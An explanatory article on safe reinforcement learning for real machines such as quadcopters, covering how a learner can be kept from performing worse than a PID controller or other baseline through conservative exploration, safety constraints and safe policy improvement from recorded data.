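# Safe reinforcement learning on real machines: keeping a learner from doing worse than a human or a classical controller

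## Why should a learning vehicle or quadcopter do no worse than the controller it replaces?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher scores, so nobody has to show it the right move. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) explains that the method suits tasks such as chess, where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

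When a learner controls a car, a quadcopter or a satellite, its errors can damage hardware that costs money and may injure people nearby. Such machines also tend to have a competent controller already, either a human operator or conventional control software. This existing controller is the *baseline*, and the owner can always keep it. A learner that ends up performing worse than the baseline is therefore useless. One that performs worse only for its first month must later outperform the baseline by enough to make up for the loss, and the machine may be destroyed before then.

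### Hovering as a learning problem

A quadcopter is a small aircraft with four rotors, and its simplest task, hovering, fits into a few numbers. Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, describes a simulator for the Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone. Forty-eight times a second the program reads the drone's *state*, which consists of twelve numbers for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. It responds with an *action*, four motor speeds. The simulator works out where the drone goes next and returns a *reward*:

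reward = −|height − 1| − 0.1 × (sideways distance) − 0.05 × (speed) − 0.05 × (|roll| + |pitch|) + 0.5 if at the target − 100 if crashed

Distances are in metres, and the target is a point one metre up. A run lasts at most ten seconds, or 480 steps. It ends early if the drone falls below ground level, tips past 90 degrees or climbs above three metres.

A *policy* is the rule a controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. The *return* is the total reward over a run, so a drone that stayed perfectly on target for all 480 steps would collect 240. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain sum is enough here.) *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with probability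 epsilon and otherwise picks the action that looks best so far. Practitioners often start with a high epsilon and lower it over time.

### The controller already on board

The usual baseline on a quadcopter is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The developers of PX4, an autopilot for drones, call PID the most widespread control technique. It needs no learning. At every instant it compares where the drone is with where it should be and adds up three corrections. In Tayal's simulator the position part reads:

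desired acceleration = Kp × (position error) + Ki × (position error summed over time) + Kd × (velocity error) + an upward term that cancels gravity

For height, Kp is 1.0 and Kd is 2.0. Suppose the drone is 20 centimetres too low and rising at 10 centimetres a second. The proportional term is 0.2 m/s² upwards and the derivative term is 0.2 m/s² downwards, so they cancel and the drone keeps rising at the same speed. Ten centimetres higher, the derivative term is larger than the proportional term, so the drone slows down. The integral term grows while an error persists, and engineers include it to counter steady disturbances such as wind. Further PID loops turn the desired acceleration into tilt, and the tilt into motor speeds.

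Somebody has to choose the gains, which is itself a cautious kind of trial and error. According to PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, in the innermost loop too much proportional gain causes fast oscillations, too little derivative gain causes overshoot, and too much integral gain causes slow oscillations. The default gains are low for safety. The guide tells users to raise them by 20 to 30 percent at a time and to land before changing anything.

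A classical controller is hard to beat at hovering. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a six-second test on a Crazyflie quadcopter in which the standard PID controller held its position more accurately than a controller trained by reinforcement learning, though the learned controller's motor commands were slightly smoother. The PID controller used its factory gains, and tuning them might have increased its advantage.

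A learner could still improve on the existing controller. In Tayal's simulation, a steady wind of 0.9 metres a second plus turbulence makes the PID-controlled drone drift downwind at about 0.1 metres a second. The case for learning is much stronger at racing speeds. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, note that learned controllers have beaten expert human pilots in drone races. The problem is how a learner behaves while it is still learning.

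### Why a drone is not a video game

A program learning a video game can lose ten thousand times without harm, because the game restarts after each loss. The guarantees in much of the theory of exploration rely on a similar assumption, that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that from any state some policy leads back to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe this informally as the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." A crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own, and they argue that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

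Their alternative is to allow only exploratory policies from which the machine could still return home, with a probability that the user sets, whenever the experimenter recalls it. They don't require certainty, because an unlucky sequence of events could always break the machine. Novice pilots of model helicopters do much the same when they lift off a few inches and land again, staying low enough that cutting the power does no harm.

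Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a very general setting a learner cannot be sure of both finding the best policy and surviving. An agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment that a computer could simulate has to keep trying everything. Unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, it will with probability 1 either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to reach destruction. This result depends heavily on the agent being unable to rule out any computable world in advance, whereas a drone engineer knows about gravity, the mass of the aircraft and the position of the walls. The theorem does not mean that a drone with that knowledge built in will be destroyed or incapacitated, but it does suggest that safety has to come from such knowledge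 or from a mentor, because exploration alone will not provide it. Cohen and colleagues' own agent leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run performs at least as well as the mentor does.

Resetting a real drone also takes effort. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) had a Crazyflie quadcopter learn to hover without a simulator, demonstrations or prior knowledge of its dynamics. They first flew it on random motor commands and trained a neural network to predict how it moved. The drone then flew in batches of ten flights, using the network's predictions to choose its actions, and the team retrained the network as data came in. The first controlled flights showed little ability, and many early ones ended when the drone tilted beyond 40 degrees and an emergency stop cut the motors. After three minutes of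 flight data, the drone could hover for up to six seconds.

The learning was quick, but it still wore out the hardware. After a collision, the motor signals needed for level flight shifted by more than 10 percent, so the network's predictions no longer matched the drone. Replacing parts changed the dynamics again. Sensor noise grew with age, a battery lasted about seven minutes, and the team abandoned the data from one series of tests because performance had become inconsistent. Lambert and colleagues wrote that their method was "not yet an alternative" to PID. However, the Crazyflie's own PID controller also drifted into failure after a similar time when it had no external measurement of position.

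Most learning algorithms need far more than three minutes. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) trained a quadcopter in simulation to hover after losing a propeller. A learner that needed 100,000 ten-second flights on a real Crazyflie would spend more than eleven days in the air and use about 2,400 battery charges.

Unlike a program learning to play a video game, a car that gathers experience on a public road can harm pedestrians who never agreed to take part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats self-driving cars as an example of this, since their makers advertise that they use data from vehicles on the road to refine their algorithms. In two accidents the paper discusses, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the probable cause to inadequate safety measures rather than to the technical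 failures themselves.

### The worst moment is the first

Random exploration does the most damage at the start, when the policy is arbitrary and the share of random actions is usually highest. A quadcopter can tolerate very little of it. Tayal's figures for the Crazyflie imply that, ignoring drag and motor lag, the drone would tip past 90 degrees in about a quarter of a second, or twelve control steps, if the two motors on one side pushed 10 percent harder than hovering requires and the other two pushed 10 percent less.

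The drone already has a controller that could have flown every one of those early flights, so the learner's crashes count as losses against that baseline. A game with no existing player has no such baseline. Suppose the PID controller, pushed about by wind, averages a return of 200, and the learner will eventually reach the full 240. If the learner crashes at once on each of its first hundred flights, scoring about −100 each time, it falls 30,000 points behind. At 40 points gained per flight, it needs another 750 good flights to catch up. That might be worthwhile if only the total return mattered, but the learner would also have crashed real aircraft a hundred times.

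### A floor on performance and a limit on harm

"No worse than the existing controller" can mean two things. One is the *never-worse requirement*, that the learner's performance must stay at or above the baseline's, within a stated tolerance and probability. Formal versions differ on whether this applies to each run or to the accumulated total. The other is a *safety constraint*, a limit on states or actions that must hold whatever the return, such as a minimum distance from people. The hover task shows why even a good reward function may not merge the two.

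If the PID controller still averages 200, a learned policy that scores 240 on 99 flights out of 100 and crashes immediately on the other beats it, with an average return of about 237. It could crash on one flight in nine and still have the higher average. But even at one crash in a hundred, a given drone has only a 37 percent chance of surviving its first hundred flights, which is less than 17 minutes of flying. An average over many runs is a poor guide to what will happen to one machine when there are states it can't recover from. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses these "fatal states" as a standard concern of safe reinforcement learning. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes daily, and that in a hospital one of them could kill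 someone.

A drone that keeps its motors off hits nobody and breaks nothing, so it satisfies any sensible safety constraint. But it fails the performance floor completely, because it loses about one point per step for being a metre too low and finishes near −480. Under this reward it even scores below a drone that crashes in the first instant, which loses only 100 points before the run ends. An algorithm that maximised return alone would therefore rank crashing at once above staying on the ground.

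A larger crash penalty would reverse that ranking, and designers do adjust penalties for this reason. But a policy that crashes can still earn a higher total reward if its gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. When a limit is absolute, engineers tend to enforce it separately, for instance with a *safety filter* that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones.

### When the demands apply

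Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote a widely used definition of safe reinforcement learning, by Javier García and colleagues, which requires reasonable performance "and/or" respect for safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. One method can fit this definition by performing reasonably during learning, and another by respecting safety constraints only during deployment, so it matters which requirement a method meets and when.

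A crash during training in simulation wastes only a moment of computing time, so the two demands apply only to the trained policy, not to what the learner does during that training.

When a controller learns on the real machine, both demands can apply from its first action. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, describe "single-life" applications, in which the controller must avoid harm on the first trial, such as drug dosing for a new patient. They observe that engineers often prefer classical control for critical systems for this reason, even though it depends heavily on an accurate model.

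Finally, engineers can use a *frozen policy*, which no longer changes once it is in service. According to Ren and colleagues, engineers usually train learning-based quadcopter controllers in simulation and then freeze them. This removes the danger of exploration, but the controller can't adjust to a draining battery, worn hardware or an error in the simulator.

A guarantee for one period, such as training, does not carry over to another. A policy that flies better than the PID controller once it stops learning may have wrecked a dozen drones during training, and an algorithm that never caused a crash may still produce a mediocre policy. Some systems go through more than one period. Ren and colleagues trained a cautious policy in simulation, which took seconds, and then let it keep learning in flight, where its peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds. A requirement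 never to do worse than the existing controller would be hardest to meet during those 100 seconds because, as they point out, a quadcopter near its limits can fail catastrophically after a minor deviation.

### Safe exploration as an AI safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) includes safe exploration in its short list of practical research problems. The paper argues that every autonomous learner must sometimes take actions that do not look best, and that it understands their consequences poorly. In an Atari game, the worst outcome is a lower score, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground or damage property. Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, because they either act at random or treat untried actions optimistically. More sophisticated exploration could be worse still, since a bad plan carried out consistently may do more harm than scattered random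 moves.

Engineers at the time already had a working solution, which was to hard-code an escape. For example, a helicopter that comes too close to the ground overrides its learned policy and climbs. The paper grants that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but argues that nobody could list every failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid.

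Several of its more general suggestions suit flying machines. A quadcopter high above the ground can explore freely, because a human or another policy has time to rescue it. A learner may dive as long as a trusted policy could still pull out. Having a human approve each risky action is harder to arrange, since the actions may come too often or too fast for anyone to judge, as they would for a drone that makes 48 decisions a second.

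Nearly all of this concerns catastrophe, so it belongs with safety constraints. The paper says less about keeping performance above a minimum. It mentions policy updates that are good with high probability, and it proposes building a baseline policy from human demonstrations and limiting how far exploration may stray from it.

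## Can a learner explore without its results falling below the baseline?

*Conservative exploration* keeps a learner's performance close to the baseline's while it learns. Theorists first studied it in the *multi-armed bandit*, a much simpler setting than flight. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it does not know. A pick doesn't change the rewards available in later rounds, so a bad one lowers the reward only in its own round.

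The usual measure of success is *regret*, the reward the best arm would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each arm and picks the arm whose range reaches highest. The range is wide for an arm with few trials, so UCB tries every arm in the early rounds, including the bad ones.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a baseline to this problem. They imagined a company whose manager would like to experiment with its web page but cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of current revenue at any point. Their constraint reads:

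learner's expected reward over rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's expected reward over rounds 1 to t, for every t

Alpha is the tolerated loss, which is 0.1 for this company. The condition must hold for every t because a learner that only had to meet it at the end could lose heavily at first and make up for it later.

### A budget for exploration

Each time the learner plays the baseline, it earns the full baseline reward, while the floor rises by only a fraction 1 − α of that amount. The difference is added to a budget that the learner can use to explore.

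Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode (one complete run of the task), alpha is 0.1, and an untried policy might earn 0. Every episode raises the floor by 9, so a baseline episode adds 1 to the budget and an episode that earns nothing removes 9. Nine baseline episodes therefore allow one trial, since the total after ten episodes is at least 90 and the floor is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the trial earns nothing, the learner returns to the baseline for nine more episodes and may then try again.

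The rule thus permits up to one disastrous episode in ten for as long as the machine runs. It permits them more often as the learner improves. A learner whose policy earns 12 adds 3 to the budget per episode, so three good episodes offset one that earns nothing.

In the hovering example, where the PID controller averaged 200 and a crash scored −100, fourteen PID flights would keep the total score within the tolerance after one crash. Adding 100 points to every flight's score would reduce that number to nine without changing how the drone flies, so a percentage tolerance means little until the designer has decided what counts as zero.

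### How bandit algorithms spend the budget

The obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline until the accumulated budget covers the largest loss that UCB is likely to incur, then switch to UCB. This multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, that is a factor of about twenty.

In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes the arm that UCB proposes and makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after playing it. If the estimate is not negative, it plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline. With high probability the constraint holds in every round, and meeting it adds a term to the regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of about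 this size in the worst case. The extra regret is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm, because playing it then loses little.

In simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one other arm averaged 0.6 and three averaged 0.4. With an alpha of 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to problems such as advertising, where the options change from one visitor to the next. They described each option by a list of features and assumed that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so trying one option also gives information about others. Their algorithm explores only if the accumulated reward would stay above the floor under the worst weights consistent with the data. The total reward lost to caution stays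 constant however long the learner runs. The basic version assumes that the company knows its current strategy's expected reward from past records, and a second version estimates it.

These guarantees concern expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) guarantees with certainty a floor on the rewards the learner actually receives. As in the worked example above, its algorithm tries a new arm only if the total reward would meet the floor even if that arm returned zero. This requires that rewards are never negative and that the baseline's reward is known or has known limits.

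### Why a floor is harder to define for a machine

On a drone, a bad action may leave the aircraft tilted and falling, in a state that the PID controller would never have entered. Handing control back to the PID controller may then add nothing to the budget for a while. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) provided the first analysis of conservative exploration for problems in which an action affects later states, and considered four ways of writing the constraint.

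One approach is to treat each policy as an arm, with its long-run average reward per step as the arm's reward. But a policy with an excellent long-run average can still do badly for the first few hundred steps, depending on where it starts. A learner that keeps switching policies may never run any of them long enough to get past those steps.

An owner would probably prefer a condition on realised rewards, under which the total the learner collects never falls below (1 − α) times what the baseline would have collected. Garcelon and colleagues say this is impossible, because even the optimal policy can collect low rewards by chance. Allowing for chance would require a margin that grows with the square root of time. Du and colleagues could offer certainty only because their baseline rounds are predictable and a bad round does not affect the next.

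Taking expectations on both sides removes the effect of luck. The learner's side then becomes an average over every run it could have had, including runs in which it saw different data and so chose different policies. But the learner has only one run, which is not enough to estimate that average. It could simulate its own learning in an estimated model of the world, but this would take too much computation and the error would grow with time.

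The adopted condition applies to the sequence of policies that the learner actually chose. At every step, with high probability, the expected total reward of that sequence from the starting state must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total. A learner can check this from its own data, but the condition does not guarantee the rewards in any particular run. If a gust destroys a drone whose policies were good on average, the condition still holds. It also treats the sequence as fixed in advance, although the learner chose each policy in response to earlier rewards.

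### The CUCRL2 algorithm

Garcelon and colleagues built their algorithm, CUCRL2, on an existing one called UCRL2, which explores by optimism much as UCB does. It works on problems with a finite list of states and actions. It divides time into stretches, keeps one policy throughout each stretch, and never resets the process. Each stretch goes as follows:

1. Use all the data so far, including data from the baseline, to estimate the rewards and the chance of moving from each state to each other state. Put a confidence range around every estimate. Together the ranges define a set of plausible models of the process.
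2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in the most favourable plausible model.
3. Evaluate that policy in the least favourable plausible model, which gives a low estimate of what it will earn.
4. Add up the low estimates for all the policies used so far, with the known value for stretches on the baseline. Subtract an allowance for the time that each policy needs to settle after a switch, and include a forecast for the coming stretch, which may be at most one step longer than the last.
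5. If the total still satisfies the constraint, run the new policy for this stretch. Otherwise run the baseline.
6. End the stretch when it reaches its maximum length or when the visits to some combination of state and action have doubled, then start again.

The check in step 4 requires knowing the baseline's long-run average reward and how much its early rewards depend on the starting state. Garcelon and colleagues also describe a version that estimates both, but they call it very pessimistic.

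CUCRL2's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as UCRL2's does, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the number of steps it spends on the baseline out of caution can also grow with the square root of time, whereas in bandits that number barely grows or stays constant.

In the main experiment, the learner decided each month how many items to order for a store with room for six and random demand. The baseline rule averaged a reward of 0.565, against 0.603 for the best possible policy. Over 100 simulated runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then alternated it with exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every alpha tested, while UCRL2 often violated it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when alpha was small. This is an easy test, because the baseline was already within about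 6 percent of the optimum and a store can recover from any bad order.

### Why the guarantee excludes a fatal crash

The proof for CUCRL2 assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually leads from any state to any other. This is stronger than the form of ergodicity introduced earlier, which requires only that some policy does so. The limit on regret depends on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. If a drone can be wrecked, that time is infinite and the limit becomes meaningless. The budget fails too, because a PID controller cannot earn any reward with a broken drone.

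Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets needs such a strong assumption. UCRL2 itself needs only the weaker kind. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* notes that, for a known process, fast convergence to the optimal policy requires even less, only that the agent can escape from every state and reach those that the optimal policy keeps visiting. Even that condition fails if the machine can be wrecked, because the agent cannot escape from the wrecked state.

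Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. A net under a drone serves the same purpose. Without such protection, a learner can follow Moldovan and Abbeel's return-home rule. Working with the full set of policies that satisfy the rule is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large problems, so their algorithm searches only part of the set and may miss the best exploration. It still explored better than classical methods in a simulated survey of Martian terrain.

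Garcelon and colleagues' other version avoids the assumption by using episodes of fixed length that all start from the same state. Each policy then behaves like an arm of a bandit, and the number of episodes spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically. But someone has to restore the starting state before each episode. If a drone crashes, that means supplying another one, and the analysis includes only the reward lost in the episode with the crash.

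### A floor under every episode

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected return in every episode to be at least a fixed threshold, with high probability. A learner therefore can't use earlier good episodes to make up for a bad one. If the baseline earns 10 and the threshold is 9, a policy with an expected return of 0 is never acceptable on its own.

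StepMix switches from the baseline to an optimistic new policy partway through an episode. For an episode of three steps, it builds four candidates, which follow the baseline for three, two, one or no steps and the new policy after that. It makes a low estimate of each candidate's return and picks the one with the fewest baseline steps whose estimate still meets the threshold. It then mixes in the candidate with one fewer baseline step, as much as the threshold allows. Until there is enough data to show that even the baseline meets the threshold, it follows the baseline for the whole episode.

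A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random between the baseline and the new policy at the start of an episode and keeps to that choice throughout. In the example, once the learner has measured the baseline's return accurately, EpsMix could, with probability one tenth, pick a policy that might earn 0, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The accumulated budget allowed the same rate of disasters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects can have an expected return below the threshold, and that the guarantee holds only when the average includes the random choice. They motivate the stricter constraint with a robot that should suffer no damage while it learns to walk. A floor on expected return cannot rule out damage, although a large enough penalty for damage would make it rare.

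Under both algorithms, regret grows at the slowest rate possible for a learner without the constraint. The constraint adds regret that does not grow with the number of episodes but rises steeply as the threshold approaches the baseline's return. Halving the gap between the two can quadruple the added regret. The learner must have the baseline policy but need not know its return. It can also extract a baseline from recorded data if the data is plentiful and comes from a policy that clears the threshold.

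In simulated problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms reached the optimal policy without violating the constraint, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it in early episodes. A drone's state is continuous, so its possible values cannot all be listed in a table as these five states can.

### Continuous problems

Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, dropped the table of states. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, adjusts a policy's parameters directly and returns to the accumulated constraint. It judges an untried policy by importance sampling, which reuses recorded runs and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have made more likely. This works only if the old and new policies overlap enough for the old runs to be informative about the new policy,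 which the proof assumes. The basic version also assumes that the baseline's return is known.

The researchers tested COPTIMIST with a tolerated loss of 50 percent on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The safety margins the theory prescribes made the algorithm too cautious, so the researchers capped them at a hand-picked value. COPTIMIST still never violated the constraint, but the theorem does not cover the capped version.

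For larger problems, they replaced importance sampling with neural networks that predict a policy's return, and used the disagreement among five of these networks as the margin. On two simulated walking and running tasks, this version met the constraint most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate returns, and the team had to tighten the constraint artificially to remove the remaining violations. None of these tests involved a physical machine.

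### When the baseline is uncertain, and other later results

Engineers may know little about how well their existing controller performs under new conditions. A cautious comparison uses a low estimate for the new policy and a high estimate for the baseline, but this can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose an unknown wind lowers both controllers' scores by the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 20 points. The new policy's worst case would then be 20 points below the baseline's best case even if the two performed identically. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, estimates the difference in performance directly, which in experiments greatly reduced how often the learner had to fall back on the baseline. So far the method applies to bandits.

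Other recent work on bandits changes the constraint. A 10 percent tolerance lets the total loss grow forever, since the allowed loss is 10 percent of a growing total. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the expected total loss relative to the baseline grow only logarithmically. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the floor to the expected reward of every round and assumes the baseline reward is known. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes the consequence of such a rule as "no free exploration", because earlier good rounds cannot offset a bad one.

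The result closest to a working machine limits harm instead of lost reward. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) score undesirable events, such as hitting an obstacle, as a "cost" separate from reward. They require the expected total cost of every episode to stay below a limit, with high probability. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious existing policy, called the prior. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the prior took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the prior takes over at once.

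Between episodes, SOOPER trains in a learned model of the machine. A simulated run ends wherever the prior would have to step in, and the learner receives as its reward a low estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. Training therefore favours handing over to the prior unless the learner can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The prior came from a simulator. Across five repetitions, the learner ended with about twice the prior's reward and kept average cost within the limit throughout training. The proof assumes that the prior meets the limit in every model consistent with what the engineers know at the start, and that every episode begins with a reset. It limits total regret but sets no minimum return for any one episode, so the car could drive worse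 than its prior for a while without breaking the guarantee. The researchers list two problems as unsolved: keeping the machine out of particular states with high probability, and learning from a single run without resets.

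## Can recorded data show that a new policy is no worse before it is used?

Conservative exploration runs uncertain policies on the machine and limits how much reward they can lose. An engineer may prefer to judge a new policy before it controls anything, using only recordings of the existing controller. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that developers often install a learned policy on many devices at once and cannot patch it quickly, so a bad policy may do damage for a long time.

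This problem is called *safe policy improvement*, and the usual guarantee reads:

with probability at least 1 − δ, new policy's expected return ≥ baseline's expected return − ζ

Zeta (ζ) is the tolerated loss in average performance, and delta (δ) is the tolerated chance that the guarantee is false because the recordings were misleading. If the PID controller averages 200 on the hovering task, with ζ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the new policy should average at least 190, and the engineer accepts a 5 percent risk that it won't. The guarantee covers only average performance, so δ is not the probability of a crash.

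### The price of a direct test

The simplest way to compare two controllers is to run the new one and average its returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of exp(−2nt²) on the chance that the average of n independent runs exceeds the true mean by t or more. Setting this bound to 0.05 and t to 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 runs. If the new policy's average return over 600 runs is at least 0.05 above the baseline's known mean, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the new policy is no worse.

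A policy whose true advantage is exactly 0.05 would fail this test by chance about half the time. Raising its pass rate to 95 percent takes about 2,400 runs, because halving the margin of error requires four times as many runs.

For a Crazyflie, 600 ten-second flights take 100 minutes and about 14 battery charges, which is practical. But if returns range from −480, for a drone that stays on the ground, to a perfect 240, a margin of 0.05 is 36 points, nearly the whole gap between the PID controller's 200 and a perfect score. The untested policy would also have to fly all 600 flights, and if it crashed once in a hundred, the test would wreck about six drones.

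### Reweighting recorded runs

Recordings of the baseline avoid those crashes, but they show what happened under a different policy. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference. Each recorded run gets a weight:

weight = (probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions) / (probability that the baseline would take them)

The average of weight × return then estimates the new policy's expected return. Suppose the baseline responds to a gust with a gentle correction on 80 percent of flights and a sharp one on 20 percent, while the new policy would choose each half the time. A gentle flight gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a sharp one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If gentle flights return 0.6 and sharp ones 0.8, the estimate from 100 recorded flights is (80 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.70, which is what the new policy would average.

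The weight for a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so over many steps it can become very large or very small. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 13,800; if it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A drone making 48 decisions a second takes 100 steps in about two seconds. One flight can then count for more than thousands of others, and the estimate depends on whether the recordings happen to include such a flight. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo, Thomas and Brunskill that the data needed for safe improvement with this method grows exponentially with the length of the run.

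Importance weighting also needs a baseline that varies its actions. A PID controller gives the same command whenever its inputs are the same, so its recordings alone contain no evidence about other commands. Engineers would first have to add randomness to its output.

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced *high-confidence policy improvement*, a safeguard that uses these estimates. The engineer uses one part of the recordings to find a promising policy and a separate part to test it, because the best-scoring of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. The test produces a low estimate that the new policy's true return should exceed with probability 1 − δ. The new policy replaces the baseline only if this estimate is higher than the baseline's return.

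The method needs no model of the machine, so it also applies when states are continuous. On long runs, however, the weights become so large that a rigorous lower bound on the new policy's performance is very low, and the engineer will nearly always keep the baseline.

### Changing only what the data cover

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), avoids multiplying ratios. It assumes a finite list of states and actions and access to the baseline policy, and it works as follows:

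1. Count how often each combination of state and action appears in the recordings.
2. Mark every combination that appears fewer than N times as uncertain, where N is a threshold the engineer chooses.
3. Build a model of the machine from the recorded frequencies and average rewards.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability that the baseline gives it. Put all the remaining probability on whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
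5. Evaluate the resulting policy in the model, update the estimated values, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the recordings contain them 50, 30 and 4 times. With a threshold of N = 10 recordings, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and the better of the other two gets 0.8. An action that the baseline never takes has no recordings and keeps its probability of zero, so SPIBB cannot improve on a controller that always takes the same action in a given state.

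The proof gives the tolerated loss as:

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)) − (improvement estimated in the model)

V is a limit on the size of the return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. The value of 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. For a fixed V, the loss grows in proportion to this number, whereas the error of importance weighting grows exponentially with it.

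### What SPIBB achieved in simulation

The main test was a five-by-five grid in which the learner had to reach the opposite corner. Its moves went in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of recordings, trained a policy on each, and measured the average score of all the policies and of the worst 1 percent.

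Ordinary learning from the recordings beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome made them look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst 1 percent of trials, except that it fell slightly below when the threshold was low and the dataset held only ten recorded runs. A variant that is also allowed to reduce the probability of uncertain actions did better, although the proof does not cover it.

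The small thresholds worked in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at those values. The experiments included a threshold of 20. At that value, with the grid's 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the formula is about 128, although no policy can score above 1 on this task. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take roughly 130 million recordings of each combination that SPIBB is free to change.

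The test closest to a flying machine used a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts. Its position and speed were continuous, so the team replaced exact counts with a measure of how many recorded states lay nearby, and trained a neural network. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, a standard algorithm produced policies much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also beat it in the worst 10 percent of runs. The guarantee does not cover these approximate counts.

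### Getting more from each recording

A machine often behaves the same way in different situations. A motor, for example, may fail with the same probability in many positions, so data recorded in one position is informative about the others. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts of all combinations that the engineer knows to share the same probabilities, so more combinations pass the threshold. Their method also discards any action whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action.

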